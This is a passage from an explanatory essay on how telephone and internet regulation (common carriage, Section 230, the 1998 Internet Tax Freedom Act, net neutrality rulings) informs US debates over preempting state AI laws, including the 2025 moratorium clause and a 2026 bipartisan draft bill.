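# How telecom and internet policy shaped the governance of AI

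## The older rules and how to test a comparison with them

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, court rulings, agency decisions and company promises that control how people build and use AI systems. In the United States, and to some extent in the European Union, much of it borrows from rules that governments wrote for telephone networks and later for the internet. Legislators and judges now have to decide whether an AI company must sell to every business that wants its model, whether it is legally liable for what its chatbot writes, and whether individual states may regulate it. Earlier officials faced much the same questions about telephone companies, broadband providers and websites, and people debating AI policy often start from the answers those officials gave.

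### Telephone and internet law in brief

A common carrier is a business, such as a telephone company, that must serve everyone who asks on just and reasonable terms, without unreasonable discrimination. A telephone company cannot, for example, refuse a line to a florist because it dislikes the florist's politics, or charge that florist more than the shop next door for the same service. Judges applied this duty to ferries and wagons long before Congress applied it to the telegraph. The Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required the operator of a line to the west coast to send messages impartially and in the order received, except that government messages had priority. Congress made telephone companies common carriers in 1910 and gave them a dedicated regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in 1934.

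Net neutrality, the rule that internet access providers may not block, slow or favour particular lawful traffic, applies part of this duty to broadband. Under it, a cable company with its own film service may not slow a rival's films.

Whether the FCC can impose such a rule depends on how US communications law classifies the service. Telecommunications services, such as ordinary phone calls, carry a customer's information from place to place without changing it. Information services, such as voicemail, store, process, generate or retrieve information. The FCC can regulate only telecommunications services as common carriage, under Title II of the law. Information services fall under Title I, which allows very little regulation. Broadband has features of both, and the FCC has moved it from one category to the other more than once.

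Intermediary liability concerns when a service is legally responsible for content or conduct that others put through it. Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a named plumber steals from clients. The plumber can sue the customer, but in the United States a suit against the site will almost certainly fail, because Section 230, enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Other laws offer a safe harbour, which protects a service from liability, usually on condition that it takes specified steps. US copyright law, for instance, protects a video site that removes infringing clips when the owner complains. A duty of care, by contrast, legally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and a company that fails to do so can be held liable.

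An interoperability mandate legally requires a company to let rivals' products connect to and work with its own. Such mandates are why a customer of one mobile network can call a customer of any other. Unbundling goes further by requiring an incumbent network owner to lease parts of its network to competitors at regulated prices. Under the network-sharing rules of 1996, a new phone company with no wires could rent the copper line running to a customer's house and sell service over it.

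Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 1998, for example, Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access. That statute was part of what people now call the light-touch policy of the 1990s, which combined private leadership, few new rules and federal limits on state action.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1934 | The Communications Act creates the FCC and gives it authority over interstate telephone and telegraph companies as common carriers. |
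| 1984 | AT&T, settling a federal antitrust case, gives up its local telephone companies, which become seven regional firms. |
| 1996 | The Telecommunications Act opens local telephone markets to competitors and writes the split between telecommunications and information services into statute. Section 230 passes as part of it. |
| 1998 | The Internet Tax Freedom Act stops new state and local taxes on internet access. |
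| 2010–2025 | The FCC adopts net neutrality rules in 2010, rests stronger ones on Title II in 2015, repeals them in 2017 and votes them back in 2024. A federal appeals court strikes down the 2024 order in January 2025. |
| 2022 | The EU adopts the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on "gatekeepers" (very large platforms), and the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for services that host other people's content. |

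In the American entries, Congress seldom created a new legal category for a new medium, so in 2024 lawyers were still arguing over whether broadband belonged in a category made for the telephone. The EU did write new statutes for platforms, and its AI rules followed two years later.

### What AI governance now consists of

The United States has no general AI statute, and states have legislated before Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York has passed a similar law. Both states also require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, some of which would preempt state laws like these. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties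 on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. Leading developers also made voluntary commitments to governments in 2023 and 2024 to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release.

Two terms recur in these texts. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, on which many applications are built. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time, and laws often define it by the computing power used to train it. Both terms are metaphors, as the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of 55 comparisons people have drawn for AI. "Foundation" directs attention to faults in the base that spread to whatever is built on it, and so to the liability of whoever laid the base. "Frontier" suggests danger, opportunity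 and a territory where nobody has yet organised oversight.

### What a comparison does

A historical analogy is an inference that two events which agree in one respect may also agree in another. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) describe how people use such analogies to forecast: situation X led to outcome Y, today's situation resembles X, therefore today's situation will lead to something like Y. A telecom argument in this form is that telephone companies had to serve everyone, and countless businesses grew up that depended on the telephone. Providers of foundation models resemble telephone companies, so a duty to serve everyone would let businesses grow up on top of AI models. The argument depends on that resemblance and on a causal claim speakers usually leave unstated, that the duty to serve everyone helped the earlier businesses grow.

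Maas finds that comparisons shape policy well before anyone drafts a bill, by affecting what engineers build, which academic fields study the effects, which problems reach legislators, and which remedies seem natural. They later affect how judges read the law. Many of Maas's examples concern the internet. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor whom Maas quotes, observed that "World Wide Web" suggests something grown organically and beyond regulation, while "Information Superhighway" suggests national funding and federal rules. In the mid-2000s, American judges hearing complaints about search results tended to treat a search engine like a newspaper exercising editorial choice. Judges are especially prone to such comparisons because common-law reasoning works by likening new cases to old ones, and because stretching an existing rule takes less effort than negotiating a new one.

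Michael Frank's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in 2023 as Congress began its AI hearings, draws openly on the record of internet regulation. Frank expected fights over online speech to break any bipartisan consensus on AI, and expected victims of AI harms to face the same unsettled liability law that had frustrated victims of faulty software. For incident reporting, however, Frank preferred aviation's model to the technology sector's. Companies had joined a federal scheme for sharing cyber threats but shared little of use, whereas airlines reported safety incidents through an independent body that kept them anonymous, and aviation became safer.

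It is hard to tell whether comparisons with older rules influence decisions or only justify decisions made on other grounds. The standard study of this question is about foreign policy. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study the American decision to intervene in Vietnam. He concluded that officials used comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu to assess the situation and weigh their options, as well as to defend the choice afterwards. Khong could show this because there was a record of what officials said in private. Most AI laws have no such record, or not yet, and a sponsor's speech about the lessons of social media is weak evidence of the sponsor's reasons.

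### How much comparisons sway people

Experiments on the general public find that analogies have real but mostly small effects. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about foreign policy crises. In each crisis, a president either did or did not justify the response with a historical analogy. The analogy raised by 7.4 percentage points the belief that the president had chosen the best strategy. It did better than an appeal to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, so much of the gain may come from hearing any sensible reason.

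Ghilani and colleagues directly tested whether a historical lesson changes people's forecasts. In their first two studies, participants read that the Second World War came about either because the Allies had been too harsh on Germany at Versailles or because they had been too soft at Munich. They then read an invented news article in which the United States took a hard or a conciliatory line with Iran over its nuclear programme. If the lesson carried over, participants should have expected trouble when American policy matched the mistake they had read about. Across four studies the effect was tiny, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (d = −0.08). Among participants who knew less than average about the current dispute, it was about three times as large (d = −0.24).

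The second figure is the relevant one for AI because most people know little about the technology. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and automation, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. People in that position want the government to act but have few settled views to check a comparison against.

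Few experiments have tested framings of AI itself. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) found that Americans who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. For a larger study, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute ran three online experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Participants read a short message, or none, and then answered questions about how AI works and which policies they would support to prevent harm. One message likened AI to an amplifier that turns up biases already in data. In a separate pilot with 250 people, 21 percent reported a changed understanding of AI after reading a one-sentence definition, and the two most effective definitions made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious.

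*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful null result. The researchers gave American participants seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human-like wording ("how they think and make the decisions they do") and half used neutral wording for the same content. A further group read unedited articles warning of catastrophe. The researchers analysed the 815 people who passed a reading test. With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. Readers of the warning articles came to think worse of AI's effect on society and to trust safety testing less. But they did not noticeably change their minds about whether the user or the developer should bear responsibility when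 AI causes harm, which is the question liability law has to answer.

Hou and colleagues measured perceptions after one sitting and did not ask about laws, and their warning group had no comparison group of its own. No participant in any of these experiments read that a chatbot is like a telephone company or a website. The participants also weren't the committee staff, lobbyists and judges who matter most here, and who encounter the same comparison for years in briefs written to persuade them. The small effects on the public therefore leave open how much an analogy can influence the drafting of laws.

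### How comparisons go wrong

*Seeing the past in the present* reports a study in which 42 political science undergraduates recommended ways to resolve an invented international crisis. Incidental similarities to past crises influenced their advice, even though those similarities had no bearing on the merits. The historian Ernest May had complained in the 1970s that policymakers take the first comparison that comes to mind and do not check whether it applies.

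A comparison can also miss the one feature on which the older rule depended. Maas gives the example of publishing AI models that someone could misuse. Advocates of openness have likened this to disclosing software flaws, which has traditionally helped defenders because the maker can issue a patch. Whether or not it holds for a particular model, the comparison assumes that a repair exists. But if a model makes it easy to deceive people, there may be nothing to patch, or the repair may take far more resources than the attack.

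A poor match can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear weapons and nuclear power for lessons about AI. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private firms lead its development, and that it is hard to detect. Hatz grants these differences but replies that writers often use the comparison in ways that don't require a close likeness: to borrow concepts, to widen the range of proposals that people take seriously, or to learn why something that worked for uranium would fail for software. This seems right, but it defends a modest use of the comparison, and proposing that Congress copy a rule involves a much stronger claim than proposing that it study one.

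The comparison may also fit some kinds of AI better than others. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggests an internet-style model for AI that poses minimal risk, and something closer to nuclear control for AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. On that view, a comparison with the internet that suits a spelling checker may be dangerous for a frontier model.

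### Three tests

Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed remedies in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how officials use history. As Donato (2024) summarises their methods in *A Framework for Foresight*, officials should separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and write down similarities and differences whenever someone offers an analogy. They should also put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask "Alexander's Question", which is what new evidence would change their minds. Khong examined the Vietnam record to ask whether analogies shape decisions or only justify them. His question and these methods yield three tests for any claim that AI policy should follow telecom or internet policy.

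The origin test is whether the older fight shaped the AI proposal. Good evidence includes copied wording, advocates who worked on both, and drafting records that mention the precedent. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, since two legislatures facing similar problems may independently write similar rules.

The feature test is whether AI shares the feature that made the older rule work. It differs slightly from Neustadt and May's approach. May wanted people to write down at least three likenesses and three differences before relying on an analogy. That is a sound way to slow people down, but a long list of likenesses can still omit the only one that matters. The feature test therefore starts with why the older rule succeeded or failed.

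The prediction test checks whether forecasts drawn from the comparison have come true. In *The Song Remains the Same*, Werbach (2018) reasoned from the internet's early commercial years to predict that companies like Uber and Airbnb would end up welcoming government engagement, and that regulators would accept creative solutions. This forecast is usable because later events can confirm or refute it. Many AI laws are too new to judge this way, and a forecast can also come true for reasons unrelated to the analogy.

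US export controls from the 1990s are a small example of how to apply the tests. They restricted exports of "high-performance computers", defined by processing speed. Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold, so officials had to raise it repeatedly. Maas cites this as a case of law that assumed a technology would change far less than it did. Current AI laws also use numerical thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law applies to models above 10^26.

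The comparison does poorly on the origin test. The export rules were based on a computer's speed, while the AI laws are based on the total computation used in training, and a scholar's later warning is not evidence that any drafter had the 1990s rules in mind. The comparison does well on the feature test, because the export limits failed when computing power grew rapidly, and the computation used to train AI has grown rapidly too.

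The prediction test gives a mixed result. If the AI thresholds followed the same course as the 1990s export rules, ordinary products would come to exceed them, and they have. Very few models had passed 10^25 operations when EU negotiators settled on that figure in 2023, but dozens had by the end of 2025. The export episode gave little reason to expect the other problem, which is that better training methods weakened the link between computing power and ability. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, came close to the leading American models on many benchmarks with, by common estimates, about a third of the EU's figure. Drafters who knew the 1990s history would have made the number easy to revise. The EU did so by letting the European Commission change it without a new statute, whereas in California a state department can only recommend a change to the legislature.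 The EU also added a way to designate a powerful model that falls below the number, but drafters would have needed to know something about AI itself to think of that.

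## The 1990s light-touch policy and the campaign to block state AI laws

The campaign to stop American states from regulating AI can be traced to internet policy, a link that the export-control comparison lacked. The person who proposed a freeze on state AI laws said the idea came from the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The Clinton administration had put its light-touch policy in writing in 1997, the year before Congress passed the Act.

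### The 1997 Framework and the 1998 tax freeze

In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its main principle was that private companies should lead and that governments should avoid new regulations, taxes and tariffs on internet commerce. Where governments had to act, the administration wanted simple and predictable rules. It warned officials not to assume that sixty years of telephone and broadcasting regulation would fit the internet, and it expected most attempts at regulation to be out of date by the time they became law. President Clinton told federal departments to follow these principles in a directive that did not bind the states (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

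The Framework left more to the states than its modern admirers tend to suggest. The administration feared that inconsistent state taxes could stifle online commerce, and that inconsistent local tort laws (the laws under which injured people sue) would lead to more lawsuits. But it asked state and local governments to agree among themselves on a uniform approach to taxation, and it asked every state to adopt the same model legislation on electronic contracts. It also conceded that self-regulation might not be enough, in the long run, to protect people who used electronic payments.

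Congress was more willing to override the states, at least on taxes. Representative Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who had written Section 230, introduced a tax bill in March 1997, months before the Framework came out. It passed in October 1998 as the Internet Tax Freedom Act, part of a large spending law. For three years, the act barred new taxes on internet access, "multiple" taxes, such as two states taxing the same online sale, and "discriminatory" taxes, such as a levy on books sold online that bookshops did not have to charge.

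Governors had objected to the loss of revenue, and the final text let states that already taxed internet access continue. It also created a 19-member commission to study how governments should tax online commerce. In 2000 the commission failed to reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations, but Congress repeatedly extended the freeze and made it permanent in 2016. The last of the older access taxes, including one in Texas, ended in 2020.

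### Thierer's "learning period"

In May 2024 Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation. The R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* confirms that Thierer drew on the 1998 Act. Thierer (2025) restated the plan for a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Congress would temporarily stop federal, state and local governments from creating certain new AI rules. This would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and officials time to learn which problems needed a law.

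Thierer stressed that existing law would still apply to AI, including consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits. The freeze targeted laws written specifically for AI. At a minimum, Thierer wanted it to cover state laws that restrict the power or capabilities of frontier models, like the one proposed in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large-scale models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Thierer also wanted Congress to consider blocking laws like Colorado's 2024 law, which is meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring.

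The plan's second precedent was a 2004 law that limits federal regulation of private human spaceflight until 2028. It is the closer match in one way, because it concerns safety rather than money. But it restricts only rules that protect the people on board, who must consent to the risk in writing. The government still regulates launches to protect people on the ground. If a frontier model helped someone attack a power grid, the people harmed would not have consented to the risk.

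Thierer submitted these comments in April 2025, and the same committee released a moratorium clause in May. This is good evidence that the idea reached Congress by this route, although Thierer denies having written any of the text. His proposal mainly concerned new rules, including federal ones, whereas the committee's clause applied to state laws already in force and did not limit federal agencies.

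Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, became the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate and drew on the same period. In remarks reproduced in the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he praised Clinton for an executive order that set a "light touch" for the internet, probably meaning the 1997 directive. He said Europe chose heavy regulation with prior approval and lost its technology industry, and that the United States now stands at "a similar fork in the road" on AI.

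### The ten-year clause

The committee placed its clause in the budget bill that contained most of President Trump's domestic programme, inside a provision on modernising the Commerce Department's computers. The clause proposed to bar state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Sullivan (2025) reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214.

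The proposed ban was broad. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reports that it covered facial recognition as well as generative AI, and would have applied to AI laws on hiring, housing and government benefits. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the clause, lists exceptions for laws that promote innovation, laws that apply generally and not just to AI, and criminal provisions. Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a Portland, Oregon, ordinance that restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Under the ban, the city could not have enforced the ordinance until 2035, and Congress had no federal rule ready to replace it.

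The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue, and the clause, a plain ban on state AI laws, affected neither. Cruz's committee therefore rewrote the clause in June so that states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband subsidies.

Several Republicans disliked both versions. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri had vowed to strip the provision out and that Rand Paul of Kentucky would support an amendment to remove it. John Cornyn of Texas worried about its effect on his state's new AI law, but also doubted that Congress could write federal rules that kept up with the technology. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate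 voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Hung overstates the vote in calling it a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose a moratorium. Cruz voted with the 99 after the deal collapsed, and Republican leaders were trying again within five months. Wyden also voted with the 99, so at least one sponsor of the 1998 tax freeze, the supposed precedent, did not think it justified the AI clause.

State officials had lobbied hard for removal. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas followed in June. They mainly objected that Congress wanted to cancel protections states had already enacted without replacing them. When the idea returned that autumn, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop.

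*AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer's testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025, cited two Democratic governors who had concerns about state AI laws. Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's AI discrimination law but warned that it would create a complex compliance regime. He asked Congress to preempt such laws and later endorsed a federal moratorium. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations".

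### From a ban to a bargain

In November 2025 Republican leaders circulated new language to preempt state AI laws, hoping to attach it to another bill that had to pass, the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) counted the failure as the White House's second major defeat of the year in Congress on AI policy. President Trump responded later that month with an executive order against state AI laws.

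The White House went back to Congress in March 2026 with a legislative framework that also dealt with child safety, copyright and liability. According to the law firm Proskauer, the administration's deadline for turning the framework into law was the end of the year.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after the AI company Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws for three years in exchange for federal duties on the largest developers.

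The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out what each side would get. Preemption would reach only state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and general laws and common-law claims (those based on court decisions and not on statutes) would survive. In return, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to:

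- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury;
- hire an auditor, licensed by a federal centre for AI standards, to check both that it followed its framework and that the framework was adequate.

Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could go to court to stop them.

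Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), citing a document that Trahan's office released, reports that the draft would displace several existing state laws, including a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft does not distinguish from preemption. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and objected that the bill would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. By contrast, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been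 sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws, and the administration's deadline was weeks away. News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs. Other proposals were circulating, including a September Senate draft and a bill written by Anthropic. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President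 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### How close the AI freeze is to the tax freeze

| | Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | House moratorium clause, 2025 | Obernolte-Trahan draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it freezes | New state and local taxes on internet access; multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce | Enforcement of state and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions | State and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models |
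| For how long | Three years at first; permanent since 2016 | Ten years | Three years |
| What state law survives | Access taxes that states already collected (until 2020), ordinary sales taxes, all laws other than taxes | General laws, laws that promote AI, criminal provisions | General laws, common-law claims, laws on use and deployment |
| What federal rule replaces it | None; Congress set up a commission to study the question | None | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers |

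The moratorium's supporters could fairly point out that the 1998 Act, like the House clause, froze state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. But the lack of a federal rule mattered much less in 1998. A state that can't tax internet access can raise the revenue another way, whereas blocking a state's rule against biased hiring systems harms the people those systems wrongly reject. The tax freeze also left states free to pass other internet laws. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, and every other state eventually followed. The House clause would have blocked an equivalent law that applied only to AI.

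Thierer responds that existing law already covers the harms. It covers some of them well. An employer that uses software to discriminate is still breaking the law, and several state attorneys general have issued guidance saying so. Existing law does less for frontier models, where the concern is a rare and very large accident. A lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to protect the victims, and the developer may not have enough money to pay damages. The state frontier laws apply before anything goes wrong, and ordinary tort law has no equivalent.

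The case for a national rule is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for taxes. Online shops now routinely use software to charge each customer the tax of that customer's state, but a developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state. If one state restricted how developers train models, that restriction would in practice apply to the whole country. This argument supports preempting state rules on development, which is where the Obernolte-Trahan draft draws the line. It supports the House clause much less, because a company can change a chatbot's warnings or a hiring tool's settings from state to state.

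The strength of the argument also depends on how much state laws conflict. A developer that publishes a safety framework for California, for example, has already done much of the work New York requires. Thierer told Congress that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, but counts of bills exaggerate the problem because most bills never pass.

The tax freeze also shows how a temporary measure can become permanent. It began as a three-year pause with a commission to study the issue, which is close to Thierer's idea of a learning period. The commission did not settle the question, but the pause stayed, partly because companies and their customers came to rely on it. A three-year freeze on state AI laws could also become permanent, though under the 2026 draft people would at least come to rely on the federal duties. The summary applies the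 three-year limit only to preemption.

### Did light touch build the American internet industry?

The moratorium's supporters also make the broader claim that American companies came to dominate the internet because of regulatory restraint in the 1990s. Thierer cites official estimates that the digital economy produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, about a tenth of American output, and supported 8.9 million jobs. These figures measure the industry's size but don't explain it, and they are also consistent with public research money or the size of the American market being the main cause.

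The most specific evidence comes from *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), which CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, published six days before the Senate vote. It starts from an estimate that state taxes which raised broadband prices by 2.5 percent would have reduced the number of connections by about five million, or 1.2 percent of fixed and 1.7 percent of mobile connections. CCIA then applies other studies of how connections affect growth and concludes that the 1998 Act added about $48 billion to American output in 2014.

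Even if every step of CCIA's calculation is right, $48 billion was about 0.3 percent of the American economy that year, a respectable gain from a tax law but far too small to explain the success of Silicon Valley. CCIA calculated the figure from prices and did not check whether take-up was lower in the states that kept their access taxes until 2020. The method also does not transfer to AI, because it depends on a tax that raises the price of a connection by a known amount, and nobody has a comparable figure for what a safety law adds to the price of an AI model.

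By the end of 1995, Netscape, whose browser brought many people to the web, had gone public, and Yahoo, Amazon and eBay were in business. The Framework came in 1997 and the tax freeze in 1998, so they can at most have helped an industry that was already growing fast. Section 230, passed in early 1996, probably mattered more, because companies that host other people's posts depend on it directly.

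Critics of the light-touch story point to the government's earlier role. The Framework acknowledged that government had helped finance the internet's early development. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, and the National Science Foundation funded the main American backbone until 1995. Antitrust law kept AT&T from controlling later developments. A 1956 settlement, long before the company's 1984 break-up, barred it from most business outside regulated communications and made it license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without charge.

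Telephone regulation was just as important, but the moratorium's supporters usually leave it out. In the *Carterfone* decision of 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach their own devices to the telephone network, which later allowed them to plug in modems. From the 1970s onwards it required the large telephone companies to sell lines to independent data services on the same terms as to their own. From 1983 it exempted those services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. An internet provider in 1995 could therefore rent ordinary business lines, and its customers could dial in for the price of a local call, which many American households could make at no extra charge.

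Thierer writes that in the 1990s there was no "Federal Internet Bureau" and no set of 50 state computer commissions, which is true of websites and online shops. But every state had a commission that regulated local telephone companies, and nearly every home user reached the internet through one of those companies. The FCC deliberately left data services themselves unregulated, which probably helped, since a new provider needed no licence and no approval for its prices. This policy worked as well as it did because the telephone companies could not refuse to carry the traffic.

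Cruz's comparison with Europe has similar problems. Cruz is right that the American economy is now more than 50 percent larger than the EU's at market exchange rates, but the gap is far smaller after adjusting for prices, and the American population has grown much faster since 1993. Cruz himself credits shale oil and gas as well as technology. The claim that Europe required prior approval for internet businesses is wrong for the relevant years. The EU's main internet law, the Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000, forbade member states to require prior authorisation for online services and limited the liability of companies that hosted other people's content.

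Europe regulated personal data more strictly from 1995, and that may have held back advertising businesses. But its start-ups also faced many languages, separate national markets and less venture capital. CCIA, citing the EU's Draghi report on competitiveness, blames a lack of harmonised rules among member states. If that diagnosis is right, the European example supports uniform rules, which the Obernolte-Trahan draft would provide for model development, but gives little support to the ten years without rules that the House clause proposed.

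The comparison with the 1990s is incomplete because a start-up that builds on an AI model buys access to the model, or to the computing power to run one, from companies with no general duty to serve rivals on equal terms. The public research money that supported the internet has a modest counterpart in the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which would give permanent legal status to a shared federal pool of data and computing power for researchers and small firms.

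After the Senate vote, Thierer predicted that the moratorium's defeat would hobble Americans' enjoyment of new computing technology and the country's ability to compete with its adversaries. In the 17 months since, states have continued to pass AI laws, and American companies still make the most capable models on the market. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the state frontier laws mostly require disclosure and California's governor vetoed the much stricter SB 1047. Nobody has yet seen how the industry would fare under the kind of law Thierer feared most.

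## Net neutrality rulings and federal agencies' attempts to override state AI laws

Congress twice declined in 2025 to freeze state AI laws, so President Trump turned to federal agencies. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices, to look for ways to override state AI laws. An agency can override state law only with power that Congress has given it. Judges worked out much of what that limit means for communications services during fifteen years of lawsuits over net neutrality.

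### How broadband changed categories

The FCC learned from two court losses that it could not impose net neutrality on broadband while classifying it as an information service. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, threw out an FCC order against Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file-sharing traffic. In 2014 the same court struck down most of the FCC's first general net neutrality rules.

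| FCC decision | Category it chose | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable broadband) | Information service | The Supreme Court upheld the choice in 2005, in *Brand X*. |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service, with net neutrality rules | The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016. |
| 2018 | Information service, with the rules repealed and states forbidden to replace them | The D.C. Circuit upheld the category in 2019 but struck down the ban on state rules. |
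| 2024 | Telecommunications service, with the rules restored | The Sixth Circuit struck down the order in January 2025. |

The FCC could reverse itself this often because the Supreme Court, in *Brand X*, had found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency's reading. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring this way and find the best reading themselves. Six months later the Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service as a matter of law. The FCC can no longer change that classification by commission vote unless the Supreme Court disagrees with the Sixth Circuit or Congress amends the statute.

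### What the judges decided about state law

In the 2018 order, the FCC also tried to stop states from replacing the net neutrality rules it was repealing. Its "Preemption Directive" barred states from imposing any rule the FCC had repealed or decided not to impose, or any rule stricter than its own. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sued along with several states and consumer groups. In *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), all three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel let the FCC reclassify broadband, but two of them struck down the directive.

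The majority found no source of authority for the directive. The FCC had just moved broadband out of Title II, which put it beyond the agency's express authority. The FCC also has ancillary authority, which lets it act on matters that no statute assigns to it when it must do so to carry out a duty that Congress did assign. In the 1960s, for example, it regulated cable television because cable affected the broadcasters it was responsible for. But in the Comcast case the D.C. Circuit had required the FCC to identify the assigned duty each time it used this power, and the FCC could not identify one for the directive.

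The agency also argued that its freedom to choose a category let it enforce nationwide the policy behind that choice. The majority replied that "agency officials cannot invest themselves with power that Congress has not conferred".

California had meanwhile copied the 2015 federal rules into state law for its own residents. Trade associations for the broadband companies sued to block the law, and their appeal led to the Ninth Circuit's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), which has the clearest account of the rule. The companies argued that the lack of federal rules was itself a federal policy, and that California was defying it. The judges compared two older Supreme Court cases:

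- *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978). The federal transportation secretary had the power to ban large oil tankers from Puget Sound and chose not to. Washington State could not then impose its own ban.
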